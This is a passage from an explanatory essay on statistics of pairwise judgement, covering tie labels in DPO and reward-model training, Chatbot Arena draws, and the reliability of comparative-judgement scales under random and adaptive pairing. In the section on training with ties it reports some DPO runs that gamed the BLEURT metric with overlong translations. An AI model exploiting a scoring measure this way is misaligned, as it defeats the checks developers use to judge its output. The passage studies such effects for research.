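The last row of the table shows the most information that graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" could provide. Grades divide the perceived difference more finely, with a threshold between each grade and the next. Even perfect grading yields only a third more information than an honest forced choice on a near-tie, but it can yield three times as much on a clear pair. Grades therefore mainly help measure the size of large gaps.

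RLHF teams have often used grades of preference strength to decide which pairs to keep. Anthropic's 2022 project discarded the weakest preferences. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers trained with DPO only on pairs in which the winner was "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses.

The developers of Llama 2 had used grades inside the reward model's training in 2023, through an adaptive margin. With a margin $m$, the model maximises

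$$\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l) - m)}}$$

so it has to put the winner further ahead to fit the label equally well, and a stronger grade brings a larger $m$. With a constant margin of $\log\theta$, this is exactly the Rao–Kupper probability of a win. A margin therefore treats a recorded win as evidence that the difference was large enough to notice. The Rao–Kupper model goes further, because it also learns from the pairs in which nobody noticed a difference.

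### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues added both tie models to DPO and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. When a pair has a winner, training raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's, as in ordinary DPO. When a pair is tied, training pulls the reward gap towards zero. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so if a tied pair is given an arbitrary winner, training raises that response's reward relative to the other's.

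For Chinese–English translation, the team sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human reference. They used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Before DPO, the model scored 61.6.

| Training | Best BLEURT score | Smallest divergence from the reference policy at that score |
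|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 |

(The table leaves out one run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7 with translations three times as long as the references, an exploit that BLEURT failed to penalise.)

Adding tied pairs slightly reduced the quality of ordinary DPO's results. DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided this loss and matched the best score while changing the policy much less. Staying close to the reference model often protects against exploits of the scoring measure, but adding ties did not always prevent them. In the French–English experiment, one DPO-D run produced translations more than four times as long as the reference translations.

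The summarisation experiment used pairs of summaries of online posts, and every pair had a winner. To create ties, the team first trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied. At one setting of the penalty, an automatic judge preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 63.7% of the time after DPO on clear pairs and 58.6% after DPO on clear and tied pairs. With the tied pairs included, DPO-RK reached 68.0% and DPO-D 68.8%. Each figure comes from 256 summaries, so the standard error is about 3 points. Across all settings, DPO-D and ordinary DPO on clear pairs had the same best result, 71.5%.

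Training on ties does not make the best policy better. The stronger argument for including them is that a model trained only on clear winners apparently learns to find a clear winner even when two translations are tied. After DPO on clear pairs with the weakest penalty, the reward gaps on new tied translations had a standard deviation of 13 logits, so the model was almost certain about most of these pairs, in one direction or the other. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3.

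Liu and colleagues tested whether correcting for forced choices helps by adding a correction for the shrinkage described above when training on Anthropic's preference data, which contains no ties. In a very small model, this raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. In a larger one, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version's responses 56% and 54% of the time, excluding ties. The correction seems to help a little, but this doesn't confirm that the original labellers chose at random when they saw no difference, because adding a margin can help for other reasons.

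When asked which of the dataset's roughly 160,000 pairs were equally good, Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553. The advantage of training with the tie model over ordinary DPO grew as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, but ties were so rare that the researchers had to build special mixtures to see this. The fourfold difference between the two labellers is a reason to be cautious about using a single threshold, since $\theta$ may depend on the labeller as much as on the responses.

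Chen and colleagues took their ties from automatic scores, and Liu and colleagues took theirs from language models. Neither team had a sizeable set of ties labelled by people.

### What people mean by a draw

People often declare ties on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that 20.4% of 1.37 million votes were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 30% to 40% in three arena datasets.

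Arena rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, predictions of later votes, including draws, improved by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Removing the same number of votes at random did not help. They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but their likelihood hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were.

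This finding is about models, so it doesn't necessarily apply to preference labels, which compare responses. If two models of very different ability both name the capital of France correctly, the draw is weak evidence about the models, but the two answers are equally good. A reward model scores answers, so it should learn from that tie.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million arena votes and found that two versions of the same model tied 44% of the time, against 35% for unrelated models. But when the versions did not tie, the votes were more one-sided than the models' Bradley–Terry scores implied, as if the gap between the scores were 1.37 times as large. This fits Thurstone's law, in which correlation between near-duplicates makes a small difference easier to judge.

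This was easier to see when Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties, which gave a multiplier of 1.37, than when they counted each tie as half a win for both sides, which gave 1.19. Forcing judges to toss a coin would, on average, produce the same result as counting half wins. If on-policy pairs behave like sibling models, forced choice would therefore hide some of the sharpest judgements in the data among arbitrary ones. Bakshi and colleagues treat the extension to reward models as a hypothesis, because their scores describe models across many prompts.

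Tests of reward models have begun to include equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has a "Ties" section in which a prompt has several correct answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number below 20. Scores of 2.0 for "7", 1.7 for "13" and 0.5 for "15" would pass. Scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 would rank the answers acceptably but fail on the margin, because the two primes are 2.0 apart while "13" is only 0.5 above "15". A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer "7" every time, even though "13" is equally correct.

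*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests ways of instructing AI judges, left out the benchmark's ties section because it did not fit the paper's evaluation setting, and kept 1,763 of the 1,865 cases.

### Equally good, too hard to tell, or divided

A "tie" label can mean that the labeller thinks the two answers are equally good. The difference in quality is then close to zero, so it makes sense to train the reward gap towards zero, as DPO-RK and DPO-D do. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that many arena draws are of this kind. Training on these labels also makes a reward model less likely to score one good answer above another without reason.

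A labeller may also choose "tie" because the comparison is too hard. For example, one of two long answers about combining medicines may contain a dangerous mistake that the labeller lacks the knowledge to spot. The answers differ greatly in quality, and training the model to score them equally would teach it that the mistake doesn't matter. A tie chosen for this reason should count as a missing label, and the pair should go to an expert or stay out of the training data. Van Daal and colleagues' judges found the decisions they got wrong difficult even when the essays were far apart in quality, so difficulty alone is poor evidence that two items are equal.

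Judges may also be divided. If half the labellers firmly prefer a warm reply and the other half a brief one, none of them would choose "tie", but a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their labels learns to score the two replies equally. An exam board can accept this because it needs a single ranking that reflects the judges' combined view. A chatbot can answer different users differently, so averaging discards useful information. Developers would do better to record who gave each label and train a model that can take the user's preferences into account.

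If judges have to pick a winner, their votes split evenly whether they disagree, find the two items equally good, or can't tell which is better. With a tie option and several labels per pair, disagreement shows up as firm votes in both directions, but the other two cases stay mixed together unless the form offers "equally good" and "too hard to tell" as separate answers. An analyst who needs forced choices can later replace the "equally good" answers with random picks, but can't work out which choices were guesses if judges were forced to choose from the start.

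## Estimating the reliability of a finished scale

After the judging, software gives every essay a score with a standard error. An exam board then needs to know how much of the resulting order reflects real differences between the essays. Reliability measures this, but its formula contains the variance of the true scores, which is unknown. We can assume a value for that variance when planning a study, but once the scores are in, we have to estimate it from the same judgements that produced them.

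### Scale separation reliability

Errors of estimation make the scores more spread out than the essays really are. If we subtract the errors' contribution from the observed variance, the remainder estimates the true variance. Dividing it by the observed variance gives scale separation reliability, or SSR:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $MSE$ is the mean of their squared standard errors. Suppose judges compare five essays until each has appeared in 16 comparisons, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.5 logits. Here are three invented results.

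| Estimated scores | $SD^2$ | $MSE$ | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| −0.9, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The scores are equally precise in all three sets, and only the differences between the essays change. In the first set the estimated true variance is 1, so the spread is 1 logit. The third result is negative, which a real share of variance can't be, because the scores differ less than errors alone would usually make them differ. This often happens by chance when essays are about equally good, and such a set provides no evidence of true differences.

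Comparative judgement researchers borrowed SSR from Rasch measurement, a way of analysing test answers. The mathematics is similar, but Rasch measurement estimates values for both people and questions, while comparative judgement estimates them only for essays. Jayasinghe and colleagues repeat a warning against adopting the measure without checking what it means in the new setting, and would prefer measures tied more directly to uncertainty about ranks.

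The standard errors come from the Bradley–Terry model, so they are correct only if the judgements are independent and all the judges share one underlying order. When judges have firm and differing tastes, the standard errors are too small and SSR is too high.

### Splitting the judges

Split-halves reliability tests agreement between judges directly. In the usual procedure, described by Kinnear and colleagues, a researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, fits the Bradley–Terry model to each group's judgements and correlates the two sets of scores. The researcher repeats this 100 or 1,000 times with new divisions and reports the mean or median correlation.

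Each group makes only half the comparisons, so its squared standard errors are about twice as large. In the first invented set, the true variance is 1 and each half would have an error variance of 0.5. The halves should therefore correlate at about 1/1.5, or 0.67, although the full scale has a reliability of 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the halving by turning a correlation of $\rho$ into $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which brings 0.67 back to 0.80. Psychologists devised the formula for tests of separate questions, and Kinnear and colleagues note that this justification does not apply to comparative judgement. The formula still holds if doubling the judgements halves the error variance.

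We should split the judges and not just the judgements. Suppose a few judges make hundreds of decisions each, and some of them always favour long essays. If we divide the judgements at random, the same judges contribute to both halves, so their preference for length raises the correlation. When we divide the judges instead, those who favour long essays will often fall unevenly between the groups, and the two scales will differ. The most extreme case in Kinnear and colleagues' data came from an unpublished study with nine novice judges, where SSR was 0.76 but the split-halves correlation was 0.26. Even after the Spearman–Brown correction it would be only 0.41, so a researcher who looked at SSR alone would have thought the scale much more reliable than it was.

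Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, examined how often SSR and the split-half correlation differ. They reanalysed 27 sets of judgements from 26 groups of judges, covering essays, job applicants' CVs, mathematical problem solving and designers' mood boards. SSR averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. For each set, they split the judges into halves in every possible way, up to 1,000 splits, and compared SSR with the correlation between the halves.

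Verhavert and colleagues compared the SSR for all the judges with the correlation between scales from two half-sized groups. On their widest estimate of the likely range, SSR could be anywhere from 0.1 below the correlation to 0.4 above it, which they called just acceptable. Some of the excess arises because each group supplied only half the data. When they used the SSR of one half instead, the likely differences ran from about −0.3 to 0.3. For five assessments that had been repeated with separate groups of judges, the range was −0.15 to 0.3. They conclude that SSR is a good indication of how well a second panel would agree with the first. This seems right on average, but a difference of 0.3 in a single study could separate a very good scale from a poor one.

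Both measures have to compare one set of estimates with another. In a simulation, a researcher chooses the true scores in advance and can square their correlation with the estimated scores. The result is called benchmark reliability, and it shows directly whether SSR is too high or too low.

### When every item is equally good

For *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma simulated sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 items. They gave the true scores a variance of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.59 or 3 and ran each of the 20 combinations 100 times. The simulated judges followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Each run first compared the items in a ring, to link them all, and then compared random pairs until the average item had been in 200 comparisons. The program recalculated SSR after every comparison.

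At a variance of zero, every item is equally good and the whole ranking is noise, so SSR should be zero. With 20 items, it was too high on average at first, but fell to about −0.2 after a few comparisons per item. With 30 items, it stayed too high until each item had about 25 comparisons. With 50 items, it came close to zero after only a few comparisons per item, and with 100 items, it did so after about 40.

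The early excess probably comes from exaggerated scores. After only a few comparisons, a lucky run can move an item's estimated score far from the average. Hamilton and Tawn point out that bias in the estimated scores inflates the standard measures of reliability.

A good average can also hide large errors in individual sets. The simulated values of SSR varied more from run to run when the true variance was small, even though the estimated variance itself varied less. Crompvoets and her co-authors found this surprising, but the invented essays suggest a simple reason. The same chance increase in observed variance changes SSR more when errors make up most of that variance. If chance raises the observed variance by 20%, SSR goes from 0.80 to 0.83 in the first set, from 0.44 to 0.54 in the second, and from −0.25 to −0.04 in the third.

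If many sets of ten chatbot answers were each exactly equal in quality, more than half of the sets would have a negative SSR, but about one in six would have an SSR above 0.3, and about one in thirty above 0.5. These rough figures assume that the errors are independent and normal, and that the standard errors are correct. A team that checked many prompts would therefore find some rankings that seemed moderately reliable, and would need to look at the whole distribution of SSR values before trusting any of them.

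When the true variance was above zero, SSR was usually close to benchmark reliability after a few comparisons per item, and almost always after 30. To produce a guideline, Crompvoets and her co-authors asked how many comparisons were needed for SSR to be no more than 0.10 below benchmark reliability in 95% of cases.

| Number of items | True variance 0.5 | 1 | 1.59 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 27 | 23 | 25 |
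| 30 | 32 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 100 | 28 | 19 | 18 | 17 |

They recommend at least 41 comparisons per item, the highest number in the table, because a researcher can't know the true variance beforehand. A stricter margin of 0.05 would take 72 comparisons in the same condition, and a margin of 0.01 more than 200. The variance itself is even harder to estimate. At a true variance of 0.5, the estimate took an average of 72 to 119 comparisons per item to settle near the right value, depending on the number of items.

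These conditions include no variances between 0 and 0.5. A spread of 0.3 logits is a variance of 0.09, so the guideline does not cover responses that similar. Crompvoets and colleagues advise using SSR only when the true variance is at least 1, the judges share the same underlying order and the pairing is not adaptive.

### Twenty comparisons or forty-one

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 real assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. The budget formula from earlier gives 9 and 36 for a spread of 1 logit. The published ranges therefore apply when items differ about as much as ordinary student work does.

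Kinnear and colleagues collected a larger and more varied sample. They asked for the original data from 102 publications, received it from 33, and added eight other reports. This gave them 101 judging sessions, about three quarters of them in education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-halves correlation was 0.79, which would be 0.88 after applying the Spearman–Brown formula. For most of the analysis they used the 64 sessions they knew were non-adaptive, because adaptive pairing inflates SSR.

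They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in 20. Crompvoets and her co-authors ask for each item to appear in 41. For 50 essays, the recommendations come to 500 and 1,025 comparisons, so the second is about twice the first.

Kinnear and colleagues also recommend aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They split the judges in each session and compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves, known as split-halves reliability. The two should be about equal if the model's assumptions hold perfectly. In practice, an SSR above 0.8 went with a correlation above 0.7 in 32 of 35 sessions. The higher threshold leaves some room for disagreements between judges that the standard errors miss. They advise reporting split-halves reliability as well when the method is used in unfamiliar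 ways, such as with items that may be hard to judge.

The recommended 20 comparisons per essay are usually enough to produce a good scale, but a researcher who wants to trust the SSR printed next to the scale needs 41. A scale may well be reliable after 15 comparisons per essay, but SSR is too uncertain at that stage to confirm it. Even 41 comparisons don't guarantee a reliable scale. At a spread of 0.3 logits, they would give a reliability of about 0.48, and an accurate SSR would be close to that.

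The disagreement is even smaller for ordinary essays. At a variance of 1.59, which Crompvoets and her co-authors consider realistic, their table shows that 16 to 23 comparisons per item are needed. They recommend more because, to be safe, they based their recommendation on the smallest set and the lowest variance above zero. That caution seems sensible for on-policy responses, and may even be insufficient.

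We can't tell from Kinnear and colleagues' data how many comparisons closely bunched items need. The number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between sessions, and differences in the judges and in the spread of the items could explain much of the rest. The lowest SSR among the 101 sessions was 0.51, whereas 20 comparisons per item would give only about 0.31 at a spread of 0.3 logits. Sessions with such closely bunched items may be missing because researchers tend to choose items that differ, as Jones and Davies advise, and because a study whose scale was mostly noise may never have been published.

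### The effect of a narrower range

Real essays are harder to rank reliably when they span a narrow range of quality. Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024), in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, had 69 judges compare 48 essays by learners of English. Examiners had placed the essays between B1+ and C1 on the European scale of language ability, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. SSR reached 0.7 after 18 comparisons per essay and 0.8 after 25, then levelled off at 0.82. In an earlier study by Paquot and others, 50 essays covered roughly the whole scale from A1 to C2, and SSR was 0.95 after 20 comparisons per essay.

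By the budget formula, these results correspond to spreads of about 0.8 and 2 logits. Essay length may also have contributed to the difference, because essays in the narrower set averaged 569 words against 272 in the other, and tired judges may be less consistent. Thwaites and colleagues think the range is the likelier explanation, since earlier research links close pairs to harder and less accurate decisions. A second set of 50 essays on five different topics also ended at 0.82, so mixing topics did no obvious harm.

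Three tasting studies, of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, are probably the most closely bunched sets in Kinnear and colleagues' collection. Their SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each product was in more than 100 comparisons. The budget formula then implies a spread of less than 0.4 logits, and with the recommended 20 comparisons per product, reliability would have been at most 0.44. The products may have tasted quite different, but people like different things, and each taster made only three or five comparisons, so their differing tastes looked like random noise when the model combined them. Disagreement lowers SSR when it is spread over many judges who each make a few comparisons, but it can inflate SSR when a few judges make most of them, as seems to have happened with the nine novice judges.

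The spread of a scale in logits therefore depends on the judges as well as the items. In one pair of assessments that Verhavert and colleagues analysed, nine medical professors and 35 laypeople judged the same 22 students' reflections on their internships. The professors' scale had an SSR of 0.77 after 19 comparisons per text, while the laypeople's had an SSR of 0.67 after 30. These correspond to spreads of about 0.8 and 0.5 logits. People who choose between chatbot answers may resemble tasters or laypeople more than examiners. If so, a preference dataset could have a small spread even before training makes the responses alike.

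*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 study of language models as evaluators, shows that bunching can make a ranking unreliable even when the measurements behind it are repeatable. The study describes each AI judge by an angle and calculates the angle separately from random halves of the test items. On three scoring tasks, a judge's two angles differed by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees on average, and the order of the judges in one half correlated with the order in the other at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74. On a fourth set of items, the average difference was similar, at 2.2 degrees, but the correlation between the two orders was about zero. All 40 judges lay between 85 and 90 degrees on that set, so a difference of about 2 degrees was enough to change their order.

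The same thing can happen to responses during RLHF. Suppose the answers to a prompt have a spread of 1 logit in an early batch and 0.3 in a later one. With 16 comparisons per answer, reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.26. A team that still quoted the first figure would greatly overstate the reliability of its new ranking.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so no one can calculate SSR from them. Developers more often report how frequently two labellers agree, but this figure also falls when the responses are nearly alike. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent labellers make the same choice 79% of the time when the responses are 2 logits apart and 53% of the time when they are 0.5 logits apart.

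The standard error is a better figure than SSR for comparing batches. Crompvoets and colleagues mention the typical size of the errors as a possible alternative to SSR, but would prefer a measure between 0 and 1, because errors in logits are harder to interpret and to compare between studies. For a team whose responses are growing more alike, however, having the error in logits is useful. With 16 comparisons per answer, the standard error is about 0.5 logits in both batches, while the spread falls from 1 to 0.3. The team can then see that the answers have changed without any change in precision. This works only if the same kind of people label both batches, because a less consistent group would shrink the spread even if the answers were no more alike.

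## Pairing similar essays adaptively, and the reliability it overstates

The advice not to rely on SSR when pairing is adaptive goes back to a dispute about adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ). In ACJ, software uses the results so far to choose which essays to compare next, so that judges can skip comparisons with an obvious winner. If essays have a spread of 2 logits, a random pair gives on average about half as much information as an evenly matched one, so ideal pairing could nearly halve the number of comparisons needed.

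### How the software chooses pairs

The standard version of ACJ comes from e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that assessed school pupils' design portfolios. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial in which six judges shared twenty paper portfolios and kept having to wait for portfolios that others were using. The team then put the portfolios on a website and let software choose the pairs.

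In the first round the software pairs portfolios at random, and the winner of each comparison gets a point. In the next three rounds it pairs portfolios that have the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds the portfolios fall into five groups, with 0 to 4 points.

From then on, the software estimates a score for every portfolio and looks for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. At that gap, the better portfolio should win two comparisons in three, so each comparison provides about 90% of the maximum information and the judge still has some difference to notice. The software re-estimates the scores once every portfolio has been compared again. It also evens out the number of comparisons per portfolio and never shows a judge the same pair twice. In the main e-scape trial, judging stopped after 17 rounds.

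Whitehouse and Pollitt needed only three tournament-style rounds for their geography essays. From the fourth round, they also kept one essay from each pair for the judge's next comparison, so the judge had only one new essay to read.

### High reliability from few judgements

The e-scape judges compared less than 6% of the possible pairs of portfolios, and the reported reliability was 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported 0.97 from 3,519 judgements of their 564 essays. They also cite a trial in which 54 judges compared 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged 9 to 11, with a reliability of 0.96. For comparison, two examiners' marks on a similar geography question had correlated at only 0.59. ACJ therefore seemed far more reliable than marking.

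Each geography essay had been in only about 12 comparisons, though, far fewer than the 26 to 37 that a reliability of 0.90 normally takes. The scale was also very wide, running from −12.7 logits for the worst essay to 10.5 for the best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of the best beating the worst were therefore about 12 billion to one. The scores correlated with the essays' original marks at 0.63. Whitehouse and Pollitt thought the marks might be partly to blame for the correlation being no higher, because examiners had to combine three different marking schemes in their heads. This may be right, but it doesn't explain how about 12 comparisons per essay could separate the essays so well.

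Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, offered a different explanation. They presented Bramley's simulations of ACJ, in which adaptive pairing produced SSR values above 0.8 even from random data. Simulated judges who in effect tossed a coin could therefore produce a scale that passed the usual test of reliability. According to De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022), in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*, Bramley also found that a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as an SSR of 0.95.

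### Eight identical essays

A small example shows how coin tosses can produce a wide scale. Take eight copies of the same essay, A to H, and give them three tournament rounds. Every result is pure chance, and this is one way it could turn out:

| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 (random pairs) | A beats E, B beats F, C beats G, D beats H |
| 2 (same number of wins) | A beats C, B beats D, E beats G, F beats H |
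| 3 (same number of wins) | A beats B, C beats F, E beats D, G beats H |

A has three wins, B, C and E have two, D, F and G have one, and H has none. Three rounds of this kind always end with these totals, whichever essays win. Random pairing gives the same totals on average, because each essay has one chance in eight of winning all three comparisons and three chances in eight of winning two. We therefore can't detect a problem by counting wins.

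The difference is in the opponents. A beat the three essays with two wins, which lost to no other essay, and the essays with one win beat only H. In all twelve comparisons, the winner finished with one more win than the loser, so no result contradicts the order.

To turn the wins into scores, we can use the common correction that counts 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7. For an essay compared three times, it counts three wins as 2.7, two as 1.9, one as 1.1 and none as 0.3. The next table compares the Bradley–Terry scores from these rounds with the scores that the same totals would earn against opponents of average quality, which random pairing roughly provides.

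| Wins | Number of essays | Score against average opponents | Score in the tournament rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.2 | −3.3 |

The tournament scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits instead of 1.2, although the essays are identical. Essay A is now 6.6 logits above H, which implies odds of 729 to 1 that a judge would prefer A, when the true odds are even.

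After three rounds the standard errors are nearly as large as the spread of the scores, so SSR is still low. It rises in the later rounds, when the software pairs essays with similar estimated scores. These pairs are the most informative under the model, so the standard errors fall quickly. Ten comparisons between A and H would probably expose the mistake, but the software avoids this pair because the model predicts an easy win for A. A comparison between A and B can narrow only the gap between those two, and a lucky run elsewhere may widen another gap. SSR then rises because the scores are too far apart and the standard errors are small.

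Hamilton and Tawn describe the same process for good essays. When two strong essays of similar quality are compared, one has to win, and its estimated score becomes very high because it has beaten a strong opponent. With enough judgements, the two would share the wins and the winner's score would come down, but most assessments stop well before that.

They also prove that the same results give the same Bradley–Terry scores whether the software paired the essays randomly or adaptively. But adaptive pairing makes results that exaggerate the differences between essays more likely. Hamilton and Tawn compare this to a known problem with counting successes. Suppose we toss a fair coin until the first head, then estimate the chance of heads as one divided by the number of tosses. One head in three tosses gives an estimate of a third, just as it would if we had planned to toss three times. But the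 average estimate is 0.69, because half the time we stop after one toss with an estimate of 1.

### A test with real essays

Pollitt objected in 2015 that Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments, and ran others with a more realistic spread of quality. But that spread came from earlier ACJ studies, so if adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread in those studies, the argument was circular. Only real essays with an independent check on the scale could settle the question.

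*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) provided such a check, using 150 GCSE English essays from 2014. Candidates had written a diary entry or blog about something that made them change their mind, usually in about 500 words (*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*). Eighteen examiners judged the essays in adaptively chosen pairs, and sixteen others judged the same essays in random pairs. The examiners from the adaptive study also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing. Because this compared good essays directly with bad ones, the resulting scores showed how far the adaptive scale had stretched.

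| Pairing | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of the scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 14.4 | 4.65 | 0.97 reported, 0.84 after correction |
| Random | 13.3 | 1.77 | 0.72 |

(The reliabilities come from the final version of the study, published in 2019.)

If the errors stay the same size, a reliability of 0.84 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 logits, less than half that of the adaptive scale. Hamilton and Tawn also point out that the adaptive judgements alone had a higher SSR than all the studies combined, even though the combined data contained more than twice as many judgements. This is odd because more evidence from the same essays should not make a scale less reliable.

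The corrected figure is still higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have brought a real gain, as theory predicts for essays with this much spread. However, different examiners judged the two sets, which could account for some of the difference.

Vitello and Bramley also compared both scales with the Principal Examiner's marks for the same essays and for a different essay by each candidate. The random scale agreed slightly better with these marks. If both scales measure the same quality, their correlations with an outside mark should be proportional to the square roots of their reliabilities. The adaptive scale's correlation should therefore have been 16% higher if its reliability was 0.97 against the random scale's 0.72, and 8% higher even if its reliability was only 0.84. A slight difference on 150 essays could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the adaptive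 scale was better.

### Keeping the pairs further apart

The company that ran the ACJ software, Digital Assess, had meanwhile found a problem of its own. According to Kimbell, two teams of judges separately ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. SSR was 0.95 in the trial, so the two rankings should have correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.64. (Two studies of mathematics had gone better, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 against an SSR of about 0.9.)

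Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated assessments of 100 items for the company and found that SSR was too high in the first ten rounds under every condition. Adaptive pairing made this worse when the spread of scores was small, which they associated with inexperienced judges. They recommended keeping paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, and not trusting SSR until after 15 rounds at 1.5 logits or 12 rounds at 2.5. Kimbell put these recommendations to Bramley, who thought a distance of 1.5 logits sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the inflation at a realistic spread of 1.9 logits. The company that now owns the software has adopted the recommendations.

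Bramley still asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile, since random pairing gives a trustworthy result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell replies that adaptivity is a matter of degree, so developers can reduce it and keep part of the benefit. How much they keep depends on the spread of essay quality. A pair 1.5 logits apart carries 60% of the maximum information, and a pair 2.5 logits apart carries 28%. At the spread Bramley considers realistic, random pairs already average about 50%. Pairing essays 1.5 logits apart therefore seems to give up most of the benefit, and pairing them 2.5 logits apart seems to give up all of it. Rangel-Smith and Lynch did find that adaptive pairing saved about ten rounds, but their simulations used a much wider spread, which they took to represent expert judges.

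This repair isn't available for responses that are nearly alike. In a set with a spread of 0.3 logits, fewer than one pair in 2,000 is at least 1.5 logits apart. The inflation is also worst when the spread is this small, and pairing similar responses could save almost no judging anyway.

Digital Assess kept a milder form of adaptive pairing, but No More Marking stopped developing its own version. Hamilton and Tawn accept that the reliability figures were wrong, but they regret the reluctance to use adaptive pairing. They would rather correct the scores than give up a more efficient way of collecting judgements.

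### Correcting the scores

Hamilton and Tawn tested the usual correction for essays that win every comparison, and three others, on simulated sets of 100 essays with a spread of 2 logits and 20 comparisons per essay. All four recovered the right spread when the pairs were random, but only one did with tournament pairing. They then applied the corrections to the judgements from Vitello and Bramley's study and got the following standard deviations, in logits.

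| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's correction for small samples | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Adjusted win totals (20 out of 20 becomes 19.7) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary comparisons with an average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Imaginary comparisons between all essays, weaker | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary comparisons between all essays, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

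With all the judgements, the choice of correction matters little and the estimated spread is about 1.2 to 1.5 logits, but with the adaptive judgements alone the estimates range from 1.4 to 4.6 logits.

The usual correction adjusts win totals, and it fails because adaptive pairing evens the totals out. A very good essay is soon compared only with other good essays, so it wins about half the time. If it wins 11 of 20 comparisons, the correction changes the total to 10.97, which barely changes its score.

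The most successful correction adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction between every two essays. In the weaker version, these fractions add up to 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per essay. Some of the added losses are to much worse essays, which would be almost impossible if the scores were very spread out, so the model moves the scores closer together. This partly replaces the comparisons between good and bad essays that the adaptive pairing left out. No single strength is right everywhere, since the stronger version suited the adaptive judgements but narrowed the scores from the random ones too much.

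Hamilton and Tawn therefore prefer to measure the exaggeration by simulation. Their method, a form of bootstrapping, treats the estimated scores as true, simulates the whole assessment 40 times with the same pairing rules, and estimates new scores each time. Suppose an essay has an estimated score of 3 logits, and the simulated assessments give it 4 on average. The process has exaggerated its score by 1 logit, so the corrected score is 2. In their tests this removed nearly all the bias, whatever the shape of the distribution.

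To use the method, a researcher must know exactly how the software chose the pairs. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to Vitello and Bramley's essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. The simulations also assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the simulations can't correct for a few judges with unusual tastes.

### Better pairs from the start

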